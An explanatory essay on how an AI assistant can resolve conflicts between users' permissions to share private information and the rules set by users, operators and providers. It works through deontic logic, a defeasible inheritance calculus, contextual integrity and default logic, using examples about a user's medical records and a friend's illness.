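# When a user's permission to share information conflicts with an AI assistant's rules

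## How a user's permission comes to conflict with an assistant's rules

AI assistants that read e-mail, manage calendars or remember earlier conversations hold private information about their users and other people in their users' lives. The companies that build and run these assistants give them general rules about sharing this information. Users add their own instructions, and an instruction that allows a disclosure can conflict with one of those rules, or with something the same user said a year earlier.

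*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) gives the example of Karli, who first tells her assistant, "Do not share my medical records." After she marries, she says, "You may tell my husband what prescriptions I'm taking." Later she has children and says, "You must share my health conditions with my children." Taken literally, the three instructions cannot all hold, because prescriptions are part of a medical record and the first instruction bans sharing her records with anyone, including her husband and children.

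A human listener would hardly notice the difficulty and would take the second and third sentences as exceptions to the first. People talk this way because, as Olson and colleagues point out, stating every exception in advance would be difficult or impossible. An assistant has to draw the same inference by some procedure, and the inference can go wrong. For this reason, they distinguish what Karli has said from what she believes. An assistant may conclude from her ban on sharing medical records that her mother should not hear about her prescriptions. Karli may have no objection but never have said so.

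### The parties and their rules

In this story every instruction comes from Karli and concerns Karli. Most assistants serve more parties. The user gives the assistant its tasks. The operator is the business or developer that sets up the assistant for its users, and the provider is the company that supplies the underlying model. The data subject is the person the information is about, and the recipient is whoever receives it.

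Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, describe an employee called Sasha, who handles confidential documents with a "work companion". Sasha's company runs the tool on its own infrastructure, but a language model from an outside firm does the processing. Sasha is the user, the company is the operator and the outside firm is the provider. Any client or colleague who appears in the documents is a data subject, probably without knowing it. According to *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026), a person who talks to an AI system is usually both the sender and the subject of the information. The people the user writes about are data subjects too.

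Permission can lift some rules against sharing but not others. A default restriction applies until someone with the authority to lift it does so. For example, Karli's assistant might not share her health information until she allows it. A fixed rule applies whatever the user says. A hospital might bar its assistant from showing one patient's file to another, even if a patient tells it to.

The wording of a rule often doesn't make clear whether a user's permission can lift it. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer for their users, includes a defensive prompt that makes the agent consider who will read a message before drafting it. One of the prompt's examples is a family group thread, where medical and financial details do not belong. The agent must apply such norms without asking the user for clarification. The prompt does not cover a user who wants the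 whole family to know about an operation, so the agent cannot tell from it whether the user's wish lifts the restriction.

### Obligation, prohibition and permission

A norm, as Olson and colleagues use the word, is a judgement that some behaviour is obligatory, optional or impermissible, usually in a particular context. The logic of such judgements is deontic logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out a traditional scheme that defines all the other notions from obligation. If OB p means "it is obligatory that p", then:

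- p is impermissible when OB ¬p holds, that is, when its omission is obligatory;
- p is permissible when OB ¬p does not hold;
- p is optional when neither OB p nor OB ¬p holds.

Every act is therefore exactly one of obligatory, optional or impermissible. Karli's sentence about her husband makes a disclosure optional, and her sentence about her children makes one obligatory. Both are permissions in the sense that they allow the assistant to speak. The scheme depends on obligations never conflicting, which means that OB p and OB ¬p cannot both be true. If Karli says incompatible things about a disclosure, the assistant has to set aside a conclusion from one of her sentences before it acts, because the disclosure can have only one status.

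The definition of "permissible" covers any act that no norm forbids, so it blurs the difference between explicit permission and the absence of a ban. That difference matters a great deal for private information. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) gives the example of a set of rules with a norm that people may have cats or not, as they like, and no norm about bobcats. Cats are therefore permitted in what is called the "strong" sense, and bobcats only in the "weak" sense.

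Explicit permission, unlike silence, can make an exception to a prohibition. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, give two examples: a building site whose sign bars everyone except authorised personnel, and an online shopper who lets the seller use personal data only for delivery and related purposes. They add that an explicit permission makes sense even where no contrary prohibition yet exists, because it can keep a later one from applying. If Karli had never mentioned her husband, an operator's new ban on sharing health data would not conflict with any permission from her. Once she has said "you may tell him", the two conflict, and somebody must decide which prevails.

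An assistant also needs a default for acts that its rules don't address. Olson and colleagues distinguish prohibitive closure, under which an act is forbidden unless the assistant can show that it is permitted, from permissive closure, under which an act is permitted unless the assistant can show that it is forbidden. They consider the permissive default reasonable for walking or sitting and the prohibitive one more reasonable for sharing sensitive information. Under prohibitive closure, even a user's first permission is an exception, because it lifts a ban that nobody had to state. If Karli says only that the assistant may tell her husband about her prescriptions, everything else in her records stays private.

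It is harder to decide how far such an exception reaches. Governatori and colleagues ask whether an explicit permission for one thing extends to whatever follows from it. Karli allowed the assistant to tell her husband that she takes insulin, and he will conclude from this that she has diabetes. She never mentioned disclosing the diabetes, but the assistant can hardly reveal one without the other.

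### Three kinds of conflict

An earlier paper, *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024), sorts conflicts by comparing the acts that each norm covers, an idea taken from the legal philosopher Alf Ross. Two norms conflict only if their verdicts are inconsistent and their contexts overlap, so a ban that applies on working days does not conflict with a permission that applies on Sundays.

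A prohibition and a permission conflict directly when they cover exactly the same acts, such as "Do not tell my husband about my prescriptions" and "You may tell my husband about my prescriptions."

An indirect conflict arises when one norm subsumes the other, meaning it covers everything the other covers and more. Karli's ban on sharing her medical records, for example, subsumes her permission to tell her husband about her prescriptions. The permission can also be the broader norm; for example, Karli might allow the assistant to share her records in general but forbid it to tell her husband about her prescriptions.

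In an intersecting conflict, two norms overlap only in part. In one of the test dialogues that Olson and colleagues wrote for their 2026 paper, a user named Plato forbids the assistant to share his drink preferences with Socrates, then allows it to share his juice preferences. Both norms apply to telling Socrates about juice. Only the ban applies to telling Socrates about soda, and only the permission applies to telling a third person about juice.

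Such overlaps can be hard to detect. In another of their examples, Karli gives permission to share her medical records but also says, "Do not upset my husband." The second instruction does not mention information, so the assistant will find the conflict only if it can predict how her husband will take the news. The researchers acknowledge that their method assumes this kind of background knowledge.

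### The traditional tie-breakers

Designers of multi-agent systems, in which several programs interact, commonly use three maxims to settle conflicts between norms. The more specific norm prevails under *lex specialis*, the more recent one under *lex posterior*, and the one from the higher authority under *lex superior*. Under the first two, Karli's permission about prescriptions prevails over her general ban because it is more specific and she gave it later. The third doesn't apply as long as she is the only person making rules.

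The maxims can also disagree. If the order is reversed, so that Karli first says her children must hear about her health conditions and later says, "Do not share my medical records," the instruction about the children is more specific but the ban is more recent. Olson and colleagues follow the ban and treat the earlier instruction as withdrawn. That is plausible if Karli has changed her mind, but less so if she was thinking of strangers when she gave the ban. Even then, there is a practical reason to follow the ban, because an assistant that wrongly keeps quiet can usually correct the mistake after asking her, but it cannot take back what the children have already heard. In their 2024 paper, Olson and colleagues go further and call specificity a "red herring", arguing that if the narrower norm wins regardless of order, the two norms never truly contradicted each other.

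A user's recent, narrow permission may conflict with an operator's older, broad prohibition. The maxims that prefer newer and more specific instructions then favour the user, while the maxim that prefers instructions from a higher-ranking source may favour the operator. The maxims don't determine which of them takes priority. The providers of ChatGPT and Claude deal with this by ranking instructions according to who gives them.

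A formal system may reach no verdict when nobody has ranked its rules. Governatori and colleagues imagine a park with one rule that forbids vehicles to enter and another that requires them to enter in an emergency. Without information about which rule is stronger, their logic derives neither a prohibition on entering nor an obligation to enter. Entering is then weakly permitted, because no prohibition has been derived. That result may do little harm in a park, but for a medical record it would mean that an unresolved conflict between two rules allows the record to be shared. This is a strong argument for combining any tie-breaking method with prohibitive closure.

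### Contextual integrity

The tie-breakers compare norms by their breadth, date and source, regardless of whether a disclosure suits its setting. Contextual integrity, a theory developed by the privacy scholar Helen Nissenbaum, starts from that question. Even a critique, *the danger of contextual integrity*, describes it as a dominant theory of privacy, perhaps the dominant one, among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science.

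According to the theory, a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of its social context, such as healthcare, family life or work. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes these norms with five parameters: sender, recipient, data subject, type of information and transmission principle (the condition under which the information moves). Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, gives the example of a mortgage application, and Karli's second sentence fits the same form.

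| Parameter | Mortgage application | Karli's permission |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The credit bureau | The assistant, on Karli's behalf |
| Recipient | The bank | Her husband |
| Data subject | The applicant | Karli |
| Type of information | The contents of a credit report | Her current prescriptions |
| Transmission principle | With the applicant's signed waiver | With Karli's stated permission |

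Consent is the transmission principle in both columns, but it is only one of many. People may also share information in confidence, because the law requires it, with a third party's authorisation, or in return for money. Nissenbaum argues that control over one's own information is only one part of the right to privacy, and that people who equate the two are mistaken. In her account, that control is always with respect to particular people and particular kinds of information.

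*Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) includes a test case in which a coworker knows that Jordan has a chronic illness and has Jordan's explicit permission to share this. The test keeps the permission constant and varies whether the person asking is a consulting specialist, a relative, an employer, a stranger or a journalist. The coworker could give all five the same answer if privacy were only a matter of control, but on Nissenbaum's theory the answers may differ, because changing even one parameter, such as the recipient, creates a different flow of information that must be assessed separately.

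A defender of the control view could reply that Jordan never named a recipient, so the case shows only that vague permissions need interpretation. That reply works well enough for Jordan, but it is less convincing for the secret ballot, which Nissenbaum defends as protecting democracy as well as the individual voter. If voters could waive secrecy, others could pressure them to do so, and the protection would weaken for everyone. The same reasoning offers one justification for fixed rules in an assistant, because some restrictions protect people besides the user who offers to lift them.

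### Four sources of conflict

The simplest source of conflict is a person with authority over her own information changing her mind about sharing it, as in Karli's story. An assistant that stores her statements with their dates has most of what it needs to work out what she wants now.

Dates help less when the scope of a permission is unclear. Karli may have been thinking of her blood-pressure tablets when she let the assistant tell her husband about her prescriptions. Two years later a doctor prescribes her an antidepressant, and her permission as worded covers it whether or not she would want it to. The setting can also change. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) considers a user who gives health information to an assistant with a lasting memory to get advice. If that information later surfaces in the user's professional life, it has moved into a context the user never consented to.

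Sometimes the permission is clear, but the person giving it lacks the authority to do so. Karli's husband cannot authorize the assistant to release her records to her employer. Karli also cannot give permission on behalf of a friend whose illness she has mentioned in her messages.

The remaining conflicts arise when two parties set rules without knowing of each other. A company's IT department might bar its assistant from sending personnel data outside the firm, while an employee who has never seen that rule tells the assistant to send her own salary history to her bank. Each has some claim to decide, and neither could have written an exception for a rule they had never heard of. Such conflicts are likely because of how companies assemble agents. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of thirty experts, who noted that a single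 agent may combine a model, plug-ins, stored memory and further agents from different contributors, which makes it hard to identify who controlled a given decision. The method Olson and colleagues propose for Karli does not cover this situation, because it follows the norms of one person at a time.

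## Resolving conflicts by the logic of obligation and permission

When all the instructions come from one person, as Karli's do, deontic logic can show exactly where two of them conflict and how much of each still applies. The usual starting point is a logic in which obligations cannot conflict.

### Ideal worlds

Standard deontic logic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the most cited and studied system in the field, explains obligation through possible worlds, or complete ways things might be. Worlds are acceptable, or "ideal", if everything that ought to happen in them does. An act is obligatory if it happens in every ideal world, impermissible if it happens in none, and optional if it happens in some but not others. If Karli's assistant must share her health conditions with her children, then the children learn about them in every ideal world.

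The logic also assumes that at least one ideal world exists, which rules out conflicting obligations. Suppose the assistant must share Karli's records and must not share them. Then it both shares and does not share them in every ideal world. This is impossible, since at least one such world exists. A permission and a ban on the same act contradict each other more directly, because "permissible" means "not impermissible".

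Dropping only the rule against conflicting obligations leaves principles that combine "must share" and "must not share" into an obligation to do both at once. A contradiction entails every other statement, so everything becomes obligatory, including posting Karli's records online. Logicians call this deontic explosion. They can prevent it by weakening another principle, but this can also block reasonable inferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who has promised one friend to meet Jones and another friend not to. The same person ought to visit Tom and, if he visits Tom, ought to give him a letter. Tom has nothing to do with the conflict about Jones, yet in most of the weakened logics it no longer follows that the person ought to give Tom the letter.

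Olson and colleagues (2024) avoid the problem differently. They allow a person's statements to contradict each other over time but assume that her beliefs at any one moment are consistent. The task is then to work out her current beliefs from everything she has said.

### How a norm carries over to other acts

They find the conflicts using deontic inheritance, the rule that if p entails q, then "p is obligatory" entails "q is obligatory". This follows because q happens whenever p does, so if p happens in every ideal world, q does too. For example, someone who must wear a helmet must wear head protection.

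Here p is the more specific act and q the more general one. Obligations pass up, from specific acts to general ones. Prohibitions pass in the opposite direction, as Karli's ban on sharing her medical records illustrates:

1. Telling her husband about her prescriptions entails sharing her medical records.
2. So not sharing her records entails not telling her husband about her prescriptions.
3. Sharing her records is impermissible, which means that *not* sharing them is obligatory.
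4. By inheritance, not telling her husband is obligatory too, so telling him is impermissible.

An optional act is neither obligatory nor impermissible. Suppose telling the husband is optional. Then the more general act of sharing records is not impermissible, because if it were, telling him would be impermissible too. Similarly, a more specific act, such as telling him by text message, cannot be obligatory, because telling him would then be obligatory as well.

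| Status of an act | What follows for more general acts | What follows for more specific acts |
|---|---|---|
| Obligatory | They are obligatory | Nothing |
| Impermissible | Nothing | They are impermissible |
| Optional | They are not impermissible | They are not obligatory |

These directions help answer the question Governatori and colleagues raised about what follows from a permission. If telling Karli's husband about her insulin always reveals her diabetes, then revealing the diabetes is the more general act, since there are other ways to reveal it. Permission to mention the insulin therefore implies that revealing the diabetes is not forbidden, but only in the sense that at least one way of revealing it is acceptable, so the assistant cannot conclude that it may discuss her diagnosis with him. If Karli instead forbids the assistant to reveal the diabetes, the ban passes down to mentioning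 the insulin, even if she never referred to insulin herself.

### A calculus for changing instructions

Olson and colleagues turned these principles into the Defeasible Deontic Inheritance Calculus. "Defeasible" means that later information can overturn a conclusion. Every norm specifies an act, a context and a time, and the calculus uses separate symbols for what a person has said and what she believes. Karli's statements stay on record permanently, while the assistant works out afresh what she believes now.

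Four rules lead from statements to beliefs. Obligations and the status "not impermissible" pass up, while prohibitions and the status "not obligatory" pass down. Each rule is a default, a rule whose conclusion holds unless something blocks it, and what blocks it is a later statement that contradicts the earlier one. Where that statement must apply depends on the direction:

- A conclusion that passes up fails if the person later contradicts the original statement with one about the same act or a more general act.
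- A conclusion that passes down fails if she later contradicts the original statement with one about an act on the path from the original act to the act in question, or about an act more specific than both.

The second condition lets a person make an exception to a ban without abolishing it. It also explains why the calculus distinguishes statements from beliefs. After Karli bans sharing her records and then lets the assistant tell her husband about her prescriptions, the assistant infers that sharing her records is not always impermissible. If that inferred belief could block other conclusions, it would cancel the ban for everyone. Only Karli's statements can block conclusions, and she has said nothing about her mother or her employer, so the ban still applies to them.

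A norm for one context also applies in every more specific context. In one of the paper's examples, a person says "You must help cook on Monday" and later "You cannot help cook in the morning." The two statements conflict only on Monday morning, when the later one prevails.

Earlier methods for multi-agent systems often resolve a conflict by rewriting the norms, but long chains of edits are hard to maintain. The calculus leaves the norms unchanged, though it has practical limits. *A Formal Theory of Norms* (Olson, 2025), a doctoral dissertation, describes these limits. It also corrects the conditions that block the four rules, so that a separate condition covers each relevant act, context and time. Without further restrictions, there may be infinitely many conditions, and in that case a program that checks them all would never finish.

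### Karli's instructions in both orders

The paper proves its theorems with examples about cooking, but the same rules apply to three acts in Karli's story. Telling her husband about her prescriptions is a way of sharing her prescriptions, which is a way of sharing her medical records, where sharing her records means sharing anything in them. The calculus represents a permission such as "You may tell my husband" as a statement that the act is optional.

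Suppose Karli gives the general ban in March and the specific permission in June.

1. In March she says, "Do not share my medical records." The ban passes down, so sharing her prescriptions and telling her husband about them are both impermissible.
2. In June she says, "You may tell my husband what prescriptions I'm taking." This later statement contradicts the ban for that one act and blocks it there.
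3. Telling her husband is now optional. The status "not impermissible" also passes up to sharing her prescriptions and sharing her records.
4. Telling her mother about the prescriptions is another way of sharing the records, and Karli has made no exception for it. The March ban still applies.

In the third step, the assistant infers that sharing Karli's records is "not impermissible", even though she has told it not to share them. On the ideal-world reading, this means only that some acceptable world contains some sharing of her records, and telling her husband is enough to make that true.

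Now suppose she says the same two things in the opposite order.

1. In March she lets the assistant tell her husband about her prescriptions. It infers that this act, and the more general acts above it, are not impermissible.
2. In June she forbids it to share her medical records. The ban passes down to sharing her prescriptions and telling her husband. She makes no later exception, so nothing blocks it.
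3. The ban also blocks everything the assistant had inferred from the March permission, because it concerns a more general act and came later.

The third step has effects beyond the ban itself. In March, the assistant could also infer that telling Karli's husband *something* about her was not impermissible, since telling him about her prescriptions is one way of doing so. The June ban doesn't cover news unrelated to her health, but the assistant has lost its only reason to think it may tell him anything about her.

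### What a general permission allows

Karli might also make her exception at the middle level. She bans sharing her medical records and later says, "You may share my prescriptions." Her husband then asks what she is taking.

The ban no longer applies to telling Karli's husband about her prescriptions, because her later statement about prescriptions lies on the path from sharing her records to telling him. But her permission does not extend to telling him either, because a more specific version of an optional act inherits only "not obligatory". The assistant can therefore conclude that it need not tell him, but not whether it may. In terms of ideal worlds, Karli's statement guarantees only that there is an acceptable world in which someone hears about her prescriptions, and that person might be her pharmacist rather than her husband.

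The gap remains no matter how narrow the permission is. "You may tell my husband what prescriptions I'm taking" doesn't establish that the assistant may text him about them, because texting is a more specific act. Replacing "may" with "must" wouldn't help, since obligations don't pass down to more specific acts either. When a later obligation overrides an earlier ban, Olson's table of results lists the outcome for these narrower acts as "lack of knowledge". Every disclosure is made in some specific way, so an assistant that applied the calculus strictly would often know that a ban had lapsed without knowing that it was allowed to share the information.

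The result can even depend on whether the assistant records a detail such as "by text message" as part of the act or part of the context, though Karli would see no difference. The permission extends to text messages if the detail is part of the context, because norms carry over to more specific contexts, but not if it is part of the act.

Philosophers know a closely related puzzle as free-choice permission. If Karli says, "You may tell my husband or my sister," people understand that the assistant may tell either of them. In standard deontic logic the sentence means only that at least one of the two disclosures is permissible. An obvious remedy is a new principle that permission to do one thing or another includes permission to do each. Combined with the rest of the logic, it has an absurd consequence:

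1. The assistant may tell Karli's husband.
2. So it may tell her husband or her employer, because permissibility passes up to the more general act.
3. So, by the new principle, it may tell her employer.

Any permission would then permit everything. One reply is that the logic is right and the free choice comes from ordinary conversation, since a speaker who meant only one person would have named that person. Another is that Karli's sentence gives two separate permissions joined by "and": the assistant may tell her husband, and it may tell her sister. This works when she lists the alternatives, but "You may share my prescriptions" doesn't list any.

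A third reply changes the definition of permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes logics of action in which an act is strongly permissible if performing it always leads to an acceptable outcome, whether or not anyone has explicitly permitted it. A permission of this kind does pass down to specific acts, and the second step of the absurd argument no longer works. But few of Karli's permissions would meet this definition. She is happy for her husband to know about her prescriptions, but perhaps not for the assistant to read them aloud while they have guests.

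Olson makes a similar choice in turning the calculus into a working program, where a permission covers every more specific act until the user states an exception. He acknowledges that this inference is unsound in terms of possible worlds, but argues that an assistant has to assume something about what people mean and that users can correct it. The assumption seems unavoidable if an assistant is ever to act on a permission, but it makes the user responsible for thinking of the guests in advance.

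### Ross's paradox and the Good Samaritan

Other objections concern the principle of inheritance itself. Alf Ross published the best-known one in 1941. If it is obligatory to mail a letter, then by inheritance it is obligatory to mail the letter or burn it. A person who burns the letter instead of mailing it therefore fulfils this second obligation.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some defenders of inheritance think the objection rests on a simple confusion, because burning the letter fulfils the weaker obligation but still violates the original one. Others say the conclusion is true but sounds wrong because nobody who knew that the letter had to be mailed would say only that it had to be mailed or burned. Critics reject inheritance and have developed logics without it.

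The paradox is fairly harmless in the calculus, where norms apply to single acts and not to either-or combinations. A general act can still cause a similar problem. If the assistant must share Karli's health conditions with her children, it infers that it must share them with someone, and telling a journalist would fulfil that obligation. But in the calculus, an obligation to tell someone doesn't imply an obligation or permission to tell a journalist. The assistant would go wrong only if it started from the general obligation and looked for the easiest way to fulfil it. It can avoid this by checking whether the particular disclosure is permitted before making it.

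The Good Samaritan paradox raises a different difficulty. Suppose Jones must help Smith, who has been robbed. If this means that it is obligatory that Smith has been robbed and Jones helps him, inheritance implies that the robbery was obligatory too. Karli might likewise tell her assistant to inform her doctor of any overdose she takes, without meaning that she ought to take one.

One reply in the literature is that such obligations are conditional: *if* Smith has been robbed, Jones must help him. This reply suits the calculus, which already separates a norm's context from the act. Olson explicitly adopts this reading, under which a context must be a fact but need not be obligatory. Karli's overdose is the context and telling the doctor is the act, so only telling the doctor becomes obligatory. The solution still depends on the assistant correctly dividing her sentence into context and act.

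### Is specificity a red herring?

Olson and colleagues call specificity a red herring, meaning that only recency resolves real conflicts. Their best evidence is a general permission combined with a narrower ban, such as "You may share my medical records" and "Do not tell my husband what prescriptions I'm taking." The ban holds whichever statement comes first. According to the 2024 paper, the two statements don't conflict, because permission to share records never implied permission to tell the husband, so the ban's specificity doesn't explain why it holds.

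| First statement | Second statement | May the assistant tell the husband, according to the calculus? | If the more specific norm always prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not share my records | You may tell my husband | Yes | Yes |
| You may tell my husband | Do not share my records | No | Yes |
| You may share my records | Do not tell my husband | No | No |
| Do not tell my husband | You may share my records | No | No |

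The argument works only if a general permission doesn't extend to each specific case. If an assistant reads "You may share my medical records" as covering every recipient, as people often mean it and as Olson's program does, the permission contradicts the ban on telling the husband, and the assistant needs a rule for choosing between them. In Olson's program the narrower ban prevails whichever instruction comes first, so the program in effect follows the specificity rule. The calculus avoided needing that rule only because its permissions were too weak to act on. Olson's table of results is inconsistent about this pair. It lists a conflict settled by recency if the ban comes second, but no conflict if the ban comes first.

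The case for recency is also weaker than the theorems suggest. Inheritance shows that "You may tell my husband" and "Do not share my records" contradict each other, but not which should take precedence. Recency prevails because the rules let only later statements block earlier ones. A designer could keep the same principles of inheritance but let narrower statements block broader ones, regardless of which came first, and get the opposite result. For each kind of conflict, Olson and colleagues first state which norm ought to prevail and then prove that their rules produce that result. The proofs are a useful check on the rules, but they are not evidence of what speakers mean.

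Lawyers have a maxim for the case where the calculus and the specificity rule give different results: *lex posterior generalis non derogat legi priori speciali* (a later general law does not repeal an earlier special one). Suppose a city lets doctors park outside a hospital and ten years later bans parking throughout the centre. Lawyers applying the maxim presume that the council did not mean to abolish the doctors' exemption, since it could easily have said so. The presumption does not hold if the new law makes clear that it allows no exceptions.

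If Karli bans sharing her records, her husband's earlier permission survives under the maxim but is withdrawn under the calculus. The two also give different results for obligations. Karli might first say that the assistant must tell her children about her health conditions, and later say that it may choose whether to share her records. The obligation to tell her children then survives under the maxim but lapses under the calculus.

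There are good reasons not to interpret a person's instructions like laws. Legislators are expected to check existing laws, so if they don't mention an exemption in a new one, that suggests they meant to keep it. Karli doesn't review her old messages before giving her assistant an instruction. She may have forgotten her husband's permission, or she may be banning disclosures precisely because she regrets it. Olson and colleagues observe that earlier work on conflicting obligations by the philosopher John Horty, who was more concerned with legal theory, treated norms as an unordered set. They consider order essential for following one person's changing wishes.

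But the order of statements can also mislead. Suppose Karli says, "You may tell my husband what prescriptions I'm taking, but otherwise do not share my medical records." If the assistant records this as two statements in the order she spoke them, the ban comes second and cancels the permission, which nobody would take her to mean. The calculus gives the correct result only if the translation of her words into logic includes the exception for her husband in the ban. The rules also use only the order of her statements, not the time between them, so a ban given two seconds after a permission has the same effect as one given two years later.

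Her wording is often better evidence of what she meant than the recency or specificity of her instructions. "Otherwise" suggests that the earlier permission stands, while "not even my family" withdraws it. If she says only "Do not share my medical records," the assistant cannot tell from recency or specificity whether she was thinking of her husband, so it should keep the records private and ask her.

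## Resolving conflicts by letting one rule defeat another

The inheritance calculus settles conflicts by the order in which one person made her statements. That order is less informative when the rules come from several parties, because whether an operator's ban came before or after a user's permission may have nothing to do with which should prevail. Another family of logics lets a designer state directly which rule defeats which.

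Suppose Karli's friend Ben has told her that he is ill, and her assistant knows this from her messages. The assistant works under four rules:

1. It must not share personal data.
2. It may share personal data if the user consents. Rule 2 outranks rule 1.
3. It must not share personal data about someone other than the user. Rule 3 outranks rule 2.
4. If that other person consents, rule 3 no longer applies.

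Karli can therefore let the assistant tell her sister about her own prescriptions, but not about Ben's illness unless Ben agrees too.

### Reiter's default rules

In *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, the computer scientist Reiter (1979) proposed a logic for drawing conclusions from incomplete information. He treated these conclusions as beliefs that later observations may overturn.

A default rule has a prerequisite, a justification and a conclusion (Piazza and Sabatini, *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, 2025). Anyone who can prove the prerequisite and cannot disprove the justification may draw the conclusion. Antoniou gives the presumption of innocence as an example. The prerequisite is that someone has been accused, and both the justification and the conclusion are that this person is innocent. A court therefore concludes that the accused is innocent unless it can prove otherwise.

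In his other legal example, Antoniou says that under German law the state usually expels foreigners who have committed a crime, but not political refugees. The expulsion rule is a default and the refugee rule is certain, so once the authorities know that someone is a refugee, they can disprove the justification for expulsion and the default does not apply.

A conflict between two defaults is harder to resolve. Thomason (2012), in a review of the philosopher John Horty's book *Reasons as Defaults*, describes Reiter's best-known example. Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. By default Quakers are pacifists, and by default Republicans are not. Applying either default first disproves the justification of the other. This produces two "extensions", or sets of conclusions reached by applying as many defaults as consistency allows. Nixon is a pacifist in one extension and not in the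 other.

Rules 1 and 2 behave the same way if nobody has ranked them. Karli has consented to the assistant sharing her prescriptions, which are personal data. In one extension the assistant concludes from rule 1 that sharing is forbidden, and in the other it concludes from rule 2 that sharing is allowed.

A credulous reasoner accepts one of the extensions, perhaps arbitrarily. A sceptical reasoner accepts only what all of them have in common, which here includes nothing about whether to share. Piazza and Sabatini argue that reasoning about norms has to be credulous, because a sceptic would discard viable obligations too early. Credulous reasoning is a poor policy for an assistant with private information, because the assistant could pick the extension that allows it to share, though it may suit someone working out what she might owe other people.

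### Horty's priorities

Horty (2012) applied default logic to conflicting obligations. *The Logic of Reasons* (Nair and Horty, 2014) gives the example of someone who has promised to meet Emma for lunch and on the way sees a friend, Max, drowning in a canal. The promise supports one action by default and the friendship supports another, so the logic produces two extensions, or acceptable sets of conclusions.

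Horty develops two accounts of what the person ought to do. On the credulous account, an obligation holds if at least one extension supports it, so the person ought to meet Emma and also ought to rescue Max. On the sceptical account, an obligation holds only if every extension supports it, so the person ought to do one or the other, but neither in particular. Thomason reports that Horty considers both accounts viable and finds the usual arguments against genuine moral conflicts unsuccessful.

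Neither account implies that the person should rescue Max, though almost anyone would say so. Horty gets that conclusion by ranking the defaults. If the reason to rescue Max has priority, only the extension with the rescue remains. Similarly, ranking rule 2 above rule 1 leaves only the extension in which the assistant may share Karli's prescriptions.

### Defeasible deontic logic

In defeasible deontic logic, the rules themselves produce obligations and permissions. It has five components:

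- **Facts** are information that the system treats as beyond doubt, such as that the message is about Ben.
- **Strict rules** have no exceptions. For instance, texting someone a diagnosis counts as sharing it.
- **Defeasible rules** hold unless something defeats them. Rule 1 is an example.
- **Defeaters** can block a conclusion but cannot establish one.
- **A superiority relation** lists which rule prevails when two rules support opposite conclusions.

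Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, uses a traffic law to show how the parts fit together. Drivers must not proceed at a red light, but they may turn right if it is safe. Human drivers see immediately that the second rule is an exception to the first. A program also needs a strict rule that turning right counts as proceeding, and a definition of "safe".

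Defeaters are needed to express permissions because they can lift a ban without creating a duty. Governatori and colleagues consider a law against U-turns at traffic lights that does not apply where a sign permits them. A designer who could use only obligations would have to write the exception as a duty to make a U-turn. If that duty outranked the ban, every driver who reached the sign would have to turn around.

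A permissive rule, meaning one that concludes that something is permitted, also avoids the problem. Governatori and colleagues find little difference between the two devices, except that a permissive rule can list several options in order of preference. Such a rule might let an assistant share Ben's diagnosis or, if a ban prevents that, say only that he is unwell. Similarly, a prohibition can be followed by a duty that applies if it is violated. For example, the assistant must not share the diagnosis, but if it does, it must inform Ben.

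The logic gives a formal meaning to the two senses of permission. Sharing is *weakly* permitted if the system cannot derive a prohibition on it. It is *strongly* permitted if two conditions hold:

- A permissive rule in favour of sharing applies.
- Every prohibition that applies loses to some higher-ranking rule in favour of sharing.

Different permissions can defeat different prohibitions, so no single permission has to defeat them all. Similarly, a prohibition can be derived only if some rule against sharing applies and each applicable permission loses to a higher-ranking prohibition. Governatori and colleagues prove that, in a consistent set of rules, whatever is strongly permitted is also weakly permitted. When no rule applies or the conflicting rules are tied, sharing is weakly permitted but not strongly permitted.

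They also show that computing all the conclusions takes time proportional to the size of the rule set, so an assistant could plausibly run such a check before sending each message.

### The verdicts of the four rules

Governatori and colleagues do not discuss Karli's four rules, but their definitions give a verdict for every combination of facts.

| Whose data? | Does Karli consent? | Does Ben consent? | What decides the case | May the assistant share? |
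|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karli's | No | – | Only rule 1 applies | No |
| Karli's | Yes | – | Rule 2 defeats rule 1 | Yes |
| Ben's | No | No | Rules 1 and 3 both forbid it | No |
| Ben's | Yes | No | Rule 3 defeats rule 2 | No |
| Ben's | No | Yes | Rule 4 cancels rule 3, but rule 1 still applies | No |
| Ben's | Yes | Yes | Rule 4 cancels rule 3, and rule 2 defeats rule 1 | Yes |

In the last row, the data are about Ben, so rule 3 would normally forbid sharing them, but his consent cancels it. Rule 1 still forbids sharing, because his illness is personal data no matter who agrees to share it. Karli's consent makes rule 2 apply, and rule 2 outranks rule 1. No other prohibition applies, so sharing is strongly permitted.

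The assistant has a reason to refuse when Ben consents but Karli does not. It knows about the illness only from Karli's messages, and she may not want it to pass on anything from them.

The table also gives the same result whether Ben has refused or nobody has asked him, because a rule that requires his consent applies only if that consent is among the facts. If Karli says "Ben doesn't mind" and the assistant records this as a fact, rule 4 cancels Ben's protection, and no rule checks whether she is right.

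### Outweighing and undercutting

Rules 2 and 4 make sharing possible in different ways. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeat, which Nair and Horty explain with an example in which Eric says that Tweety is a bird. If a more reliable witness says that Tweety is not a bird, she outweighs Eric's testimony by giving a stronger reason for the opposite conclusion. If a witness says only that Eric can't tell birds from other things, she gives no reason to think that Tweety isn't a bird, but she *undercuts* Eric's testimony, so that it no longer counts.

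Rule 2 outweighs rule 1. Karli's prescriptions are still personal data after she consents, and the reason for protecting them still applies, but her permission takes priority. Rule 4 undercuts rule 3, because rule 3 exists to protect Ben from disclosures he hasn't agreed to, and that reason no longer applies once he agrees.

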